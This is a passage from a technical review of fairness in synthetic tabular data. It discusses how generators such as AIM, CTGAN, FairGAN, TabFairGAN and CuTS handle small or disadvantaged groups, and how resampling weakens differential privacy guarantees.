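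Complexity hurt group 1 even when the groups were the same size. In the base setting, MST could not represent the distribution but rarely favoured either group. In the higher-complexity setting, it nearly always reproduced group 1 less accurately. GreedyBayes with a cap of 2 showed the same pattern. Andrey and colleagues write at one point that this generator can learn group 1's distribution in the higher-complexity setting but not group 0's, but they appear to have swapped the groups. In their set-up, group 1 has a column that needs three arrows, more than the cap allows, while group 0 needs only two.

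The complexity of a group's distribution can matter even if the generator is able to represent both groups. GreedyBayes often chose a network that did not match the true one. With equal-sized groups, this sometimes hurt group 0 and sometimes group 1, but the differences were larger when it hurt group 1, presumably because a wrong network distorts a complicated distribution more.

In the double-disadvantage setting, generators that were already too simple for group 1 reproduced it even less well when it was also small. More surprisingly, non-private AIM reproduced equal-sized groups about equally well even when group 1 was more complex, but when group 1 was a 10% minority, greater complexity made AIM reproduce it less well. Andrey and colleagues suggest that AIM's search chose a structure that was good enough for the majority but too simple for the minority.

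This is plausible because AIM scores a candidate marginal by how many people the current model has put in the wrong cells. If a missing dependence misplaces one in ten members of group 1, that is 2,000 people when the group has 20,000 members but only 400 when it has 4,000. When the group is that small, AIM can instead select a marginal that slightly improves the majority's statistics. Fitting a separate model to each group also removed the extra harm from complexity, as expected if a shared search had caused it.

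The effect of noise depended on the generator. At ε = 1, AIM reproduced the more complex group less well even when the groups were equal in size, whereas PrivBayes did not. MST hardly changed, because most of its errors came from its simple structure. At ε = 10 and 100, AIM stopped measuring early, which lowered its fidelity and shifted the differences in group 1's favour. This may be an artefact, because Andrey and colleagues had cut AIM's planned measurement rounds from the default 16 per column to 2 to save computation.

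Ten distributions from one family of networks can show that these mechanisms exist, but not how large their effects are in practice. In the census data, every generator reproduced the data for Black respondents less accurately than the data for White respondents, but it is hard to divide that error by cause because nobody knows the true distribution. All the generators in both experiments were marginals-based. Andrey and colleagues expect GANs and diffusion models to make the same kinds of error, although it is much harder to say which distributions those models can represent.

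### Training for equal accuracy

A developer can put more of the training effort into B and still aim at the real distribution. CTGAN has a mechanism for this, which Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN*, designed for rare categories in general. In 636 of the 1,048 categorical columns in their datasets, one category filled more than 90% of the rows. A generator that drops a rare category changes the overall distribution so little that the discriminator can hardly detect it. Training on extra rows from the rare category would help, but an ordinary GAN would then learn the wrong frequencies. Xu and colleagues instead train the generator to produce records for a stated category:

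1. Pick one categorical column at random, with equal probability for each.
2. Pick a category in that column with probability proportional to the logarithm of its frequency.
3. Give the generator a conditional vector, which is a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the chosen category.
4. Penalise the generator if its record has a different category in that column.
5. Draw real rows from the chosen category for the discriminator to compare with the generated ones.

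The generator learns the distribution of rows given a category, and picking that category more often does not distort this distribution. Drawing the categories of a column C at their real frequencies then recovers the whole table:

P(row) = Σₖ P(row | C = k) × P(C = k).

In the running example, the logarithms of 500 and 9,500 are 6.2 and 9.2, so when CTGAN picks the group column, B comes up 40% of the time, though it makes up only 5% of the data. The effect is smaller in tables with more categorical columns. With ten, CTGAN picks the group column one time in ten, so B's share of all training rows rises only to about 8.5%, assuming it stays at 5% when CTGAN picks any of the other nine.

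When Xu and colleagues removed the log-frequency sampling, the average score of classifiers trained on the synthetic data fell by 17.8 percentage points. When they also removed the conditional vector, the total drop was 36.5 points. On credit-card fraud, where positive cases are very rare, the score fell to zero without the sampling. These results show that the method helps to predict rare outcomes, but they are only indirect evidence about the statistics of demographic groups.

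*CTAB-GAN+* (2022) extends the scheme to clusters of values in numerical columns, but each condition still specifies only one category or cluster, so the model can misrepresent combinations of them. *MedEqualizer* (2025) reports that CTGAN, trained on MIMIC-III, produced far too few White patients who survived, especially older women. A developer could merge the sensitive attributes into one column so that each combination becomes a category. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a step applied after generation that restores missing or badly under-represented categories while largely preserving the other dependencies.

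A GAN can produce unbalanced output even from balanced data. In a test on images with two equally common groups, *RepFair-GAN* (2022) reports that 60% of the output came from the group with larger gradients (the signals that update the generator) during training. Limiting the gradients separately for each group evened out the shares. Kenfack, Arapov and colleagues proposed conditioning the GAN on the group instead in *On the Fairness of Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2021). Both methods aim for equal shares, which match the real data only if the real groups are equal in size.

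Loss weights are a more general tool. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all records, which gives B's average loss a weight of 0.05 and A's 0.95. A developer can give each group a weight of 0.5 instead. Suppose the loss is the negative log-likelihood, which penalises a generator for assigning real records a low probability. If the generator is flexible enough to fit each group separately, the loss is lowest when it matches each group's true distribution, whatever the weights. But a generator that learns the group column from the weighted loss will draw half its records from B, so the developer has to restore the groups' original shares when sampling.

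If the generator is too simple, the weights determine how the error is split between groups. In the home-ownership example, equal weights give homeowners and renters in both groups a positive rate of 20%. The TVD becomes 0.10 in each group, instead of 0.01 in A and 0.19 in B. This satisfies the definition of Andrey and colleagues even with τ = 0. But the average error per person rises from 0.019 to 0.10, and the table no longer shows any relationship between home ownership and outcome. Measuring group, home ownership and outcome together would remove the error in both groups, so adding capacity is better where the data can support it. Weights also cannot reduce B's sampling error, since B still has only 500 real records.

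With AIM, the owner can influence which marginals the generator measures. AIM takes a workload, which is a list of marginals that the owner wants to be accurate, each with a weight c. McKenna, Mullins and colleagues (2022), in *AIM*, measure success by the weighted sum of absolute count errors over the workload, divided by the number of marginals and the number of records. In each round AIM scores every candidate marginal r as

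score(r) = w(r) × (current error on r − 0.8 × σ × number of cells in r).

The current error is the sum of absolute differences between the real counts and the model's counts, and σ is the standard deviation of the privacy noise. The subtracted term is the error that a noisy measurement would leave (0.8 is √(2/π), rounded), so the bracket is the expected gain from measuring r. To get w(r), AIM multiplies the weight c of each marginal in the workload by the number of columns that marginal shares with r, then adds up the results. AIM then picks a candidate at random, strongly favouring high scores.

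One workload that McKenna and colleagues tested contains every three-way marginal that includes a chosen column. They chose the outcome column or a random one, but an owner could choose the group column. In a ten-column table, this gives 36 marginals. With c = 1 for each, the pair of group and outcome gets a weight of 44, and the pair of home ownership and outcome gets 16. If the workload held all 120 three-way marginals, every pair would have the same weight. On workloads built around one column, AIM's error was on average 1.4 times lower than PrivMRF's, the next-best generator. AIM is still in use. *PRISMA* (2026), a method for synthesising in-car telemetry, uses AIM because it did best in a recent benchmark.

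A workload built around the group column still does not single out B, because the weights apply to whole marginals and the error counts people, most of whom are in A. Noise also limits what the weights can do. In the home-ownership example, the marginal of group, home ownership and outcome has eight cells and a current error of 380. With σ = 50, the noise term is 320 and the score is positive. With σ = 70, the noise term is 448 and the score is negative, and a larger weight only makes it more negative. The owner can therefore raise the priority of B's relationships, but cannot make AIM favour a marginal whose expected noise exceeds its current error. McKenna and colleagues list workloads finer than whole marginals as an open problem.

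AIM can also report an upper bound on its error for each marginal in the workload without weakening the privacy guarantee, which would let a data owner warn users about unreliable group statistics. In a test at ε = 10, all the 95% bounds held, but they were loose. The median bound was 4.4 times the true error for marginals covered by AIM's measurements and 8.3 times for the rest.

### A faithful copy of an unjust past

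Accurate records can describe unfair treatment. If lenders wrongly turned down members of B, the copy preserves B's 10% approval rate, and a classifier trained on it may learn to turn them down again. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that faithful generation from biased data reproduces the bias. *In Defense of Synthetic Data* (Rodriguez and Howe, 2019) counts the chance to alter the data as an advantage, because small changes can protect disadvantaged groups from conclusions that reflect systematic discrimination. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, in its guidance *Synthetic data*, tells organisations to detect and correct bias when they generate the data. It gives the example of a sample that does not represent an organisation's customers, but it also asks organisations to mitigate any bias when the data inform decisions with legal or health consequences.

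Andrey and colleagues leave such corrections to the later user. They write that someone who wants a classifier with equal accuracy or equal positive rates should use a training method suited to that aim. The argument for this is that a correction needs an accurate starting point. A user who wants to close the gap in loan approvals has to know that it is 20 points. The gap would be 30 points in the no-positives table and zero in the equalised table, so a regulator who searched the equalised table for discrimination would find none. Users also disagree about what to correct. One may want equal approval rates, while another wants to remove only the part of the gap that income does not explain. Both can start from the copy, but recovering the copy from the equalised table would require the real records.

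This reply is convincing for a table meant for research or auditing. It is weaker for a table that people will mostly use to train decision systems, because it relies on later users knowing about the problem and acting on it, and the owner of a public table can ensure neither. The reply also assumes that the real data are sound, which may be false. If clinics under-diagnose members of B, the real table understates their illness, and later users can't discover this from an accurate copy. The owner may know how the records came about and can at least tell them. In its policy on synthetic data, the UK's Office for National Statistics asks producers to write guidance on how they made the data and which uses are appropriate. An owner who publishes a faithful copy could also use that guidance to describe known faults in the real records.

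## The case for changing how many records each group gets

A faithful copy of a table with 500 members of group B also has only 500, which may be too few for the people who will use it. On a second view, a synthetic table should contain enough records from each group for someone to study that group or train a model on it, even if the real table does not. Bi and colleagues describe the make-up of a synthetic population as a design target that its maker can choose instead of inheriting. Survey agencies do something similar when they interview extra people from small groups and publish weights that restore the population figures. But the agencies collect data from more people, whereas the owner of a generator only draws more records from it.

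The view is easiest to defend when the real table misrepresents the population. Suppose B makes up 15% of a lender's customers but only 5% of its records. The overall positive rate among customers is 27%, not the 29% in the copy, so raising B's share to 15% makes the table more accurate. This assumes that the recorded members of B resemble the missing ones. One could go further and raise B's share above its true level, as in the enlarged table, where B has half the records.

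### What extra records can and cannot do

As the confidence intervals for the enlarged table showed, extra synthetic records cannot reduce the 1.3-point standard error that comes from having only 500 real members of B. They do reduce the error from randomly sampling the generator. Increasing the number of synthetic members of B from 500 to 5,000 cuts that sampling error from 1.3 points to 0.4, and the total standard error from 1.9 points to 1.4.

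The owner could get the same improvement by publishing 100,000 records instead of 10,000. B would have 5,000 records and still make up 5% of the table. For someone who wants to study B, this longer table is better than the half-and-half table, which has an overall positive rate of 20% instead of 29%. The owner can correct the half-and-half table's overall rate by publishing weights of 0.1 for each B record and 1.9 for each A record, but every user has to apply them.

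The argument is stronger for training, where the ratio between the groups can matter as well as the number of records. In the home-ownership example, a classifier trained on the copy and given home ownership but not group ranks renters higher, because their overall positive rate is 34.4%, against 23.6% for homeowners. That ranking is right for A but wrong for B, so the AUC is 0.57 in A and 0.33 in B. In the half-and-half table, renters and homeowners both have a positive rate of 20%, so the classifier gives them the same score. Its AUC is then 0.5 in both groups, which is an improvement for B but a decline for A. A classifier also given the group column could learn both patterns from either table, so the extra records would help it much less.

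### Weighting the training loss

An influential method for changing a generator's mix of groups comes from work on images. Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, start with a large biased dataset and a small reference dataset that has the mix they want. Neither dataset needs group labels. If p_bias and p_ref are the two distributions and ℓ(x) is the generator's loss on record x, then

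average of ℓ(x) over p_ref = average of [p_ref(x) / p_bias(x)] × ℓ(x) over p_bias.

With the right weights, the biased data can therefore stand in for reference data. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier to distinguish reference records from biased ones.
2. Give each biased record x the weight w(x) = γ × c(x) / (1 − c(x)). Here c(x) is the classifier's probability that x came from the reference data, and γ is the ratio of biased to reference records in the classifier's training set.
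3. Give each reference record a weight of 1.
4. Train the generator on both datasets, multiplying each record's loss by its weight.

If the table records the group, the owner can skip the classifier and use the group weights described earlier. The reference dataset is useful when nobody recorded the group. Giving each group half the total weight means a weight of 10 for each member of B and 0.53 for each member of A. Uneven weights reduce precision. By the usual approximation, an overall average from these 10,000 weighted records is about as precise as one from 1,900 equally weighted records.

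Choi and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. In one setting, the biased dataset was 90% female, and the reference dataset was evenly split and ranged from a tenth of the biased dataset's size to the same size. They measured the distance between the group shares in the generated images and those in the reference data. On average, weighting made this distance 49% smaller than training on all the images with equal weights. The reduction was 24% when the biased dataset was 80% female, and 33% with four groups defined by sex and whether the person had black hair. A generator trained only on the reference images produced no recognisable faces.

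Image quality fell slightly. Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that other features become less varied, because the generator learns the additional faces from few examples. The same limit applies to B's 500 people, and the loss of variety is harder to notice in a table than in a set of similar-looking faces.

### Enlarging a group during training

Two methods for medical records enlarge small groups only temporarily, so that each group's final share matches its share in the real data. They use techniques from this second view to make a more accurate copy of the real data.

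*MedEqualizer* adds records to the real table before the final fit. Its developers, Salarian, Zhang and colleagues, applied it to MIMIC-III as follows:

1. Count the patients in each combination of sex, race and age band, and flag any combination with fewer than 150.
2. Generate enough records to bring each flagged subgroup up to 150. CTGAN can generate a requested subgroup. MedGAN and HealthGAN cannot, so the researchers trained a separate model on the real patients in each flagged subgroup.
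3. Discard records that fall outside a boundary drawn around the real data, and reject any batch that a classifier can easily distinguish from real patients.
4. Add the accepted records to the real table and fit the generator to the result.

The researchers then compared subgroup shares in the output with those in the original MIMIC-III data, using a version of log disparity. These are the numbers of subgroups in three of their categories, before and after the additions:

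| Generator | Adequately represented | Severely under-represented | Severely over-represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGAN | 31 → 44 | 25 → 12 | 17 → 14 |
| HealthGAN | 25 → 47 | 24 → 13 | 26 → 15 |
| CTGAN | 22 → 31 | 21 → 16 | 32 → 26 |

All three generators improved, although many subgroups still had badly wrong shares. (HealthGAN's figure is 47 in one passage of the paper and 38 in another.) Salarian and colleagues evaluated only the shares and did not train a classifier on the output. The method also carries a privacy risk. A model trained on a few dozen patients may well produce near-copies of real patients, which would pass both filters, and the method adds no privacy noise.

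Ramachandranpillai, Sikder and colleagues (2024), in *Bt-GAN*, change how often a GAN trains on each subgroup. They first train the GAN on health records and measure how densely its output covers each subgroup. They then continue training with more weight on subgroups it covered too thinly. This stage also penalises any dependence between the outcome and the sensitive attribute, which is a separate correction. The extra weight would produce too many records from those subgroups, so the last stage uses the discriminator from the first stage to accept or reject records according to how well they fit the real distribution. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues define success as matching the ratio of subgroups in the real data.

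### Enlarging a group for good

BayesBoost leaves small groups enlarged in the finished table. It models the data with a Bayesian network, as PrivBayes does, and then oversamples records that are under-represented or hard to predict.

*Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models* (Alattal, Draghi and colleagues, 2026) compared BayesBoost with four neural generators on a synthetic table of 10,000 people with cardiovascular risk factors and a diabetes diagnosis table of 1,879 people. Each generator ran 150 times on each table. BayesBoost nearly doubled the share of some ethnic minorities and still preserved correlations between numerical columns better than the other generators. A random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) was 91.9% accurate when trained on BayesBoost's cardiovascular records and 91.4% accurate when trained on the originals. For diabetes, the figures were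 88.2% and 90.6%.

Larger shares did not make classifiers treat groups equally. A classifier satisfies equalised odds if its true-positive and false-positive rates are the same in every group. Alattal and colleagues express this as a ratio to the rates for Asian patients, so 1 means parity. With BayesBoost's cardiovascular records, the ratio was between 1.50 and 1.71 for Black patients, depending on the classifier, and between 0.46 and 0.60 for patients of "other" ethnicity. With the original records, the ratio furthest from 1 that they mention was 1.23, for White patients.

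The best generator on this measure was a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each record into a few numbers and rebuild the record from them. Yet it had dropped some ethnic groups entirely in the sample tables the researchers plotted. A group's share of the table evidently doesn't reliably predict how a classifier will treat its members. Alattal and colleagues also warn that too much boosting can distort the data and introduce new biases.

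*Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness* (Panagiotou, Roy and Ntoutsi, 2024) tests enlargement more directly. SMOTE, the usual tool for enlarging a small class, creates a record at a random point between a real record and one of its nearest neighbours. Panagiotou and colleagues compared a version of SMOTE with four generators: CTGAN, a variational autoencoder, a Gaussian copula (a statistical model of the correlations between columns) and CART, which predicts each column with a decision tree and samples from the tree's leaves. They added the synthetic records to the real training data, trained a classifier and tested it on real records. They used four datasets, with sex as the sensitive attribute.

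They also varied which records they added. These are the results on Adult, as ranges over the five methods. The equalised odds gap is the difference between the sexes in true-positive rates plus the difference in false-positive rates.

| Training data | AUC | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Real records only | 0.798 | 0.122 |
| Both sexes equally common | 0.754–0.768 | 0.116–0.160 |
| All four combinations of sex and outcome equally common | 0.766–0.814 | 0.122–0.169 |
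| Smaller group's positive rate raised to the larger group's | 0.766–0.780 | 0.079–0.137 |

The second row most closely matches the enlarged table, because the additions changed the number of women but roughly preserved their positive rate. All five methods lowered the AUC, and only two narrowed the gap, both slightly. On German credit data, a table of 1,000 loan applicants, this kind of enlargement worsened both measures with every method. The highest AUC on Adult came from CART with all four combinations equally common. An AUC of 0.798 is unusually low for this type of classifier on Adult, so the researchers probably computed it from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. The gain may therefore partly reflect a shifted cut-off.

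The smallest gaps came from raising the smaller group's positive rate. In the running example, this would mean adding about 143 positive members to B to raise its rate from 10% to 30%. That correction changes the relationship between group and outcome, so its success supports the equalised table more than the enlarged one.

CART was the best generator in most cases. It took 1.3 seconds to fit Adult and generate 10,000 records, while CTGAN took 216 seconds. Panagiotou and colleagues found that CART also performed well on the rarest combination they tried, high-income non-White women, who have fewer than 200 records in Adult.

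### Undersampling before a private fit

Instead of adding records to small groups, an owner can discard records from large ones. Bullwinkel, Grabarz and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, tried this with four private generators:

- **MWEM** starts with a rough distribution and repeatedly corrects the statistics that it gets most wrong, using noisy measurements.
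- **A private CTGAN** adds noise to each training update.
- **PATE-CTGAN** trains several discriminators on separate parts of the data and adds noise to their combined votes.
- **MST** is the marginals-based generator described earlier.

Bullwinkel and colleagues combined the first three with QUAIL, a method that pairs a generator with a privately trained classifier. They fitted each generator to Adult, COMPAS and an income table from the American Community Survey ten times at each whole-number ε from 1 to 8, producing 80 synthetic tables per generator and dataset. They then trained a logistic regression on each table and tested it on real records not used to fit the generator.

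The researchers then repeated everything after undersampling the real training data. The sensitive attribute and the outcome each had two values, which gives four cells. They randomly discarded records from the larger cells until all four were the size of the smallest.

Without undersampling, the three generators with QUAIL often shrank the smallest cell's share of the table, while MST reproduced it almost exactly. Classifiers trained on the QUAIL generators' output also tended to have larger equalised odds gaps than classifiers trained on real data. On the American Community Survey table, the average gaps were nearly twice as large. Undersampling brought the smallest cell's share closer to a quarter and narrowed the gaps, with almost no loss of accuracy. MST gave the fairest and most accurate results even without undersampling. The privacy budget ε made little difference, as results varied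 more between runs at the same ε than between values of ε.

Bullwinkel and colleagues link fairness to the smallest cell's share, but their experiment can't show that the share is the cause. MST was the only generator without QUAIL, so QUAIL itself may have shrunk the rare cell. Undersampling also changes more than group sizes. In the running example, the smallest cell has 50 people, so undersampling keeps only 200 of the 10,000 records. Half of them are from B, and both groups have a positive rate of 50%. This removes the link between group and outcome, which could explain the fairer classifiers. On Adult, Panagiotou and colleagues equalized the same four cells by adding records, but none of their methods narrowed the gap. However, they started from real training data, while three of the private generators had made the gap worse to begin with.

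### How resampling affects the privacy budget

A generator with privacy budget ε ensures that removing one record from its input table changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. If one real person affects k records in that table, removing them all can change the probability by a factor of up to e^(kε), so that person's protection weakens to a budget of up to kε. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (2024) treats the general case, in which a privacy guarantee still holds after data-dependent preparation if each person's effect on the preparation is bounded.

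In the undersampling procedure, k is 4. Suppose one of the 50 positive members of B in the running example leaves the dataset. The smallest cell now has 49 people, so the procedure keeps only 49 from each of the other cells, and the table shrinks from 200 records to 196. A generator with a stated ε of 1 therefore guarantees only ε = 4, and the limit on how much one person can change the probability of an output rises from a factor of 2.7 to 55. With a stated ε of 8, the generator guarantees only ε = 32, which is practically no guarantee.

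This worst case can occur, for example, when the procedure publishes the size of the undersampled table with Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. The true sizes with and without the person differ by 4, so the probability densities can differ by a factor of e^(4ε). For generators that use (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the standard bound on δ also grows, by a factor of about 31 at ε = 1. Under the alternative definition, in which neighbouring tables have the same size, the stated guarantee does not apply directly, because changing one person's outcome can change the size of the undersampled table and the generator's guarantee covers only tables of equal size.

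Bullwinkel and colleagues do not adjust for this. They describe the undersampled data as "still non-private" and run the generators on it with the same stated ε as before, so their comparison gives the corrected tables up to four times the privacy budget of the uncorrected ones. Since ε had little effect on their results, the improvement might remain in a fair comparison. However, a true ε of 1 would require running the generator at 0.25, which is below the range they report. The weaker protection applies to people in the smallest cell, whom the correction is supposed to help. By contrast, each of A's 6,650 negative members has less than a 1% chance of being in the undersampled table.

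An owner can undersample without this problem. The owner first uses a small privacy budget ε₁ to get noisy counts of the four cells, then uses those counts to set a probability of keeping a record from each cell, and keeps or drops each record independently. Removing one person now removes at most one record from the generator's input, so the total privacy loss is at most ε₁ + ε₂, where ε₂ is the generator's budget. The cells will be only roughly equal in size, but this hardly matters.

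Oversampling before a private fit can do even more harm. *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* (Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues, 2024) works out the loss of privacy for rare outcomes, and the same arithmetic applies to small groups. If the owner includes each member of B ten times, removing one person removes ten records, and an ε of 1 becomes 10. Weighted counts have the same problem, because a person with a weight of 10 can change a count by 10, so the Laplace noise must be ten times larger. At ε = 0.1, the average noise rises from 10 to 100. B's positive count also rises, from 50 to 500, so its relative error stays at 20%, while A's rises from 0.35% to 6.7%.

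With SMOTE, one person can influence new records built from many neighbours. The privacy bound that Rosenblatt and colleagues derive grows exponentially with the number of columns. For a table with 25 columns and a doubled minority class, it raises an ε of 1 to about 1,100. Their own worked example gives 213, from a version of the bound with δ. Such bounds describe the worst case, and typical leakage may be much lower. *Statistical Privacy Guarantees of Machine Learning Preprocessing Techniques* (Lau and Passerat-Palmbach, 2021) estimated the leakage from regression models trained on resampled data. Leakage rose with the amount of oversampling, but less for SMOTE than for other techniques, perhaps because each new SMOTE record blends two real ones.

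Weighting records in neural training seems to cause less privacy loss, because private training caps each record's influence after applying the weights. Rosenblatt and colleagues conclude that weighting adds no privacy loss. This holds only if the weights are fixed in advance or come from a private count, since otherwise removing one person's record changes everyone's weight. The classifier in Choi and colleagues' method also uses all the records, so it would need its own share of the privacy budget. The cap also shrinks the large updates that the weights were meant to produce.

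The owner can fit the private generator to the original table and change the shares when sampling, drawing 5,000 records from the fitted distribution for B and 5,000 from the one for A. By the post-processing rule, this uses no further privacy budget. Rosenblatt and colleagues did this for rare outcomes with GEM, a neural generator fitted to noisy marginals. On eight small datasets, with ε between 0.05 and 5, a classifier trained on the balanced output ranked first among four private methods on seven of eight measures. Their main comparison did not include GEM with the original shares, so the balancing may not explain the result.

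A serious limitation of sampling after the fit is that it can't correct the generator's mistakes. If the generator has missed a pattern in B, 5,000 records will reproduce the mistake just as 500 would. Correcting the fit requires giving B more influence while the generator is being fitted to the real records, and under differential privacy that influence uses up some of the privacy budget.

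## The case for removing the link between group and outcome

Enlarging group B leaves its positive rate at 10% and A's at 30%. A third view is that a generator should correct this gap, because a model trained on a faithful copy of unfair decisions may repeat them. In *FairGAN*, Xu and Zhang (2018) make this argument about hiring, lending and policing. They want a generator whose output does not link the outcome to the group but otherwise resembles the real data.

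The easiest way to remove the link between group and outcome would be to scramble the group column. If every record gets a random group label, both groups have a positive rate of about 29%. But a classifier trained on the scrambled table can still learn that certain occupations go with a positive outcome, and if few real members of B have those occupations, it will still favour A. Xu and Zhang therefore want the other columns to be independent of the group as well, which is a much larger change to the data.

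### FairGAN: a second discriminator

In FairGAN, each record has a sensitive attribute s, an outcome y and other columns x. The program draws s at its real frequency and gives it to the generator along with random noise, and the generator returns x and y. Two discriminators then examine the result. D₁ sees all three parts and estimates the probability that the record is real. D₂ sees only x and y from a synthetic record and estimates the probability that it belongs to group 1 and not group 0. Their value functions are

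V₁ = average of log D₁(x, y, s) over real records + average of log(1 − D₁(x, y, s)) over synthetic records

V₂ = average of log D₂(x, y) over synthetic records of group 1 + average of log(1 − D₂(x, y)) over synthetic records of group 0.

Each discriminator is trained to raise its own value by guessing correctly. The generator is trained to lower V₁ + λV₂, so it must make synthetic records hard to tell from real ones and the two groups hard to tell apart. The weight λ sets the balance between these aims.

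Xu and Zhang show that with ideal discriminators the generator minimises, apart from a constant,

2 × JSD(real, synthetic) + 2λ × JSD(synthetic group 1, synthetic group 0).

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of difference that is zero only when two distributions are identical. The fairness penalty therefore doesn't depend on which group has the higher rate. If the generator overshot and gave B a higher rate than A, the penalty would rise again.

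If the real groups differ, the two terms cannot both be zero, so the minimum is a compromise between them. In the running example, with only the group and outcome columns and λ = 1, the minimum is at positive rates of about 27.9% for B and 28.9% for A. These rates are nearly equal because B's records make up only 5% of the first term, so moving B away from its real rate increases that term only slightly.

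Xu and Zhang tested FairGAN on Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They trained the generator for 2,000 passes through the data with D₁ alone, then for 2,000 more with both discriminators. On each table, without the sex column, they trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, and tested it on real people's records. The gaps are demographic parity gaps in percentage points.

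| Training data | Gap in the table | Gap in predictions for real people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 19.9 | 17.8 | 84.7% |
| Ordinary GAN | 18.0 | 17.1 | 83.6% |
| GAN with a random sex column | 0.3 | 15.8 | 83.4% |
| FairGAN, λ = 1 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 82.2% |

The third row confirms the problem with scrambling. The scrambled table has almost no gap, but the classifier trained on it has nearly as large a gap as one trained on real data. FairGAN cut the gap in predictions by about three-quarters and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. It also made sex harder to guess from the other columns, raising the average error rate from 15% in the real data to 39%, where 50% is chance. However, results varied a lot between the five synthetic tables. The 4.6-point gap had a standard deviation of 4.2 points. With a decision tree, the gap was 7.5 points.

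### TabFairGAN: a penalty with a sign

Rajabi and Garibay (2021), in *TabFairGAN*, replaced the two discriminators with a single Wasserstein critic. A critic gives each record a score that can be any number, and it learns to make the average score of real records as far above that of synthetic ones as it can. To keep this difference meaningful, training limits how steeply the score can change from one record to a similar one. Under that limit, the largest possible difference equals the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. This measure usually gives the generator a more stable signal than an ordinary discriminator does. The critic minimises

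average score of synthetic records − average score of real records + 10 × average of (slope − 1)²,

where the last term enforces the limit. In the first phase of training, the generator simply tries to get high scores, so its loss is minus the average score of synthetic records. In the second phase, its loss is

−(average score of synthetic records) + λ_f × (positive rate of the advantaged group − positive rate of the disadvantaged group).

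This formula takes no absolute value, so the penalty can be negative. With A as the advantaged group, it is 0.20λ_f for the copy and zero for the equalised table, but −0.10λ_f for a table in which B has a rate of 39% and A 29%. This rewards the generator for reversing the disparity. Only the critic counteracts this, by giving lower scores to records that look less real. The final gap depends on λ_f and on when training stops. Rajabi and Garibay chose both separately for each dataset, with λ_f between 0.5 and 2.5 and a second phase of 5 to 30 passes through the data.

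The generator was trained five times on each of four datasets. The table gives gaps in percentage points, with standard deviations over the five runs. The predictions come from a decision tree tested on real people's records.

| Dataset and sensitive attribute | Gap in real data | Gap in synthetic data | Gap in predictions | Accuracy, real → synthetic training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 19.5 | 0.9 ± 2.7 | 8.2 ± 3.8 | 81.6% → 77.3% |
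| Bank marketing, age | 12.6 | 0.1 ± 1.1 | 6.0 ± 5.6 | 87.9% → 85.4% |
| COMPAS, race | 25.8 | 0.9 ± 10.2 | 20.8 ± 7.2 | 90.3% → 86.0% |
| Law school, race | 30.2 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 15.3 ± 7.2 | 85.4% → 84.7% |

The averages are close to parity, but at least one of the five runs must have reversed the gap on each of Adult, bank marketing and COMPAS. Five numbers that are all zero or positive cannot have a standard deviation of more than √5 (about 2.2) times their mean, and the ratio is 3 for Adult and about 11 for the other two. Random variation could cause some reversals even with an unsigned penalty, but an unsigned penalty would then push the gap back towards zero. The standard deviation on COMPAS is 10 points, so an owner who publishes the table from a single run could easily get a large gap in either direction.

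The penalty also acts only on the outcome column, so the gaps between groups are much larger in predictions than in the tables. In Rajabi and Garibay's version of COMPAS, that outcome is the defendant's official risk score. Another column, the recommended level of supervision, has a correlation of 0.76 with the score, so a classifier can use it to recover much of the disparity.

### CuTS: penalising the gap in predictions

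Vero, Balunović and Vechev (2023), in *CuTS*, penalise the classifier's gap directly. Their generator is a neural network that first learns to match marginals of the real data, with TVD as the loss. They then fine-tune it by repeating these steps:

1. Generate a synthetic table.
2. Train a small classifier on that table.
3. Apply the classifier to a reference dataset and calculate the gap between the groups' predicted positive rates.
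4. Adjust the generator to reduce TVD + λ × |gap|.

The absolute value makes this penalty unsigned. CuTS can also provide differential privacy by learning from noisy marginals with a modified version of AIM's procedure and using a synthetic sample as the reference dataset. The fairness correction then uses no further privacy budget because of the post-processing rule.

Vero and colleagues tested the results with boosted decision trees, a strong type of classifier for tables. Gaps are again in percentage points.

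| Dataset and sensitive attribute | Gap: real data | Gap: CuTS | Gap: CuTS, ε = 1 | Accuracy: real data | Accuracy: CuTS | Accuracy: CuTS, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 18 | 1 | 1 | 85.4% | 82.1% | 80.9% |
| Health Heritage, age | 51 | 14 | 23 | 81.0% | 70.9% | 73.9% |
| COMPAS, race | 13 | 5 | 4 | 63.4% | 62.1% | 60.5% |

In the same tests, TabFairGAN reduced the gap on Adult to 2 points, with 79.8% accuracy. On COMPAS, its gap was 19 points, larger than with real data.

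The corrections harm prediction more than these accuracies suggest, because predicting a low income for everyone in Adult is already about 75% accurate and leaves no gap between groups. CuTS keeps about two-thirds of the real data's advantage over that baseline. AUC would be a better test, because predicting the same outcome for everyone would score no better than chance.

Vero and colleagues also tested CuTS on German credit data, with foreign workers as the protected group. Without privacy noise, CuTS reduced the gap from 28 points to 10. They report that at ε = 1, the noise removed the protected group from the generator's output, so there was no gap to measure. The training data had only 800 people, few of them in that group.

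### Sampling the outcome and the group separately

In *Balanced Mixed-Type Tabular Data Synthesis with Diffusion Models*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2024) use no penalty. They train a diffusion model to generate records with a requested outcome and requested sensitive attributes. They request outcomes at their real frequencies and draw each sensitive attribute separately, with every value equally likely. In the running example, A and B would each get 5,000 records, 1,450 of them positive. This combines the enlarged and equalised tables. The owner sets the rates directly, so there is no signed gap to overshoot.

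At each step of removing noise, the model combines three estimates of the noise in the record. Let e be the estimate without any request, e(c) the estimate for outcome c, and e(s) the estimate for group s. The model uses

e + w × [(e(c) − e) + g × (e(s) − e)],

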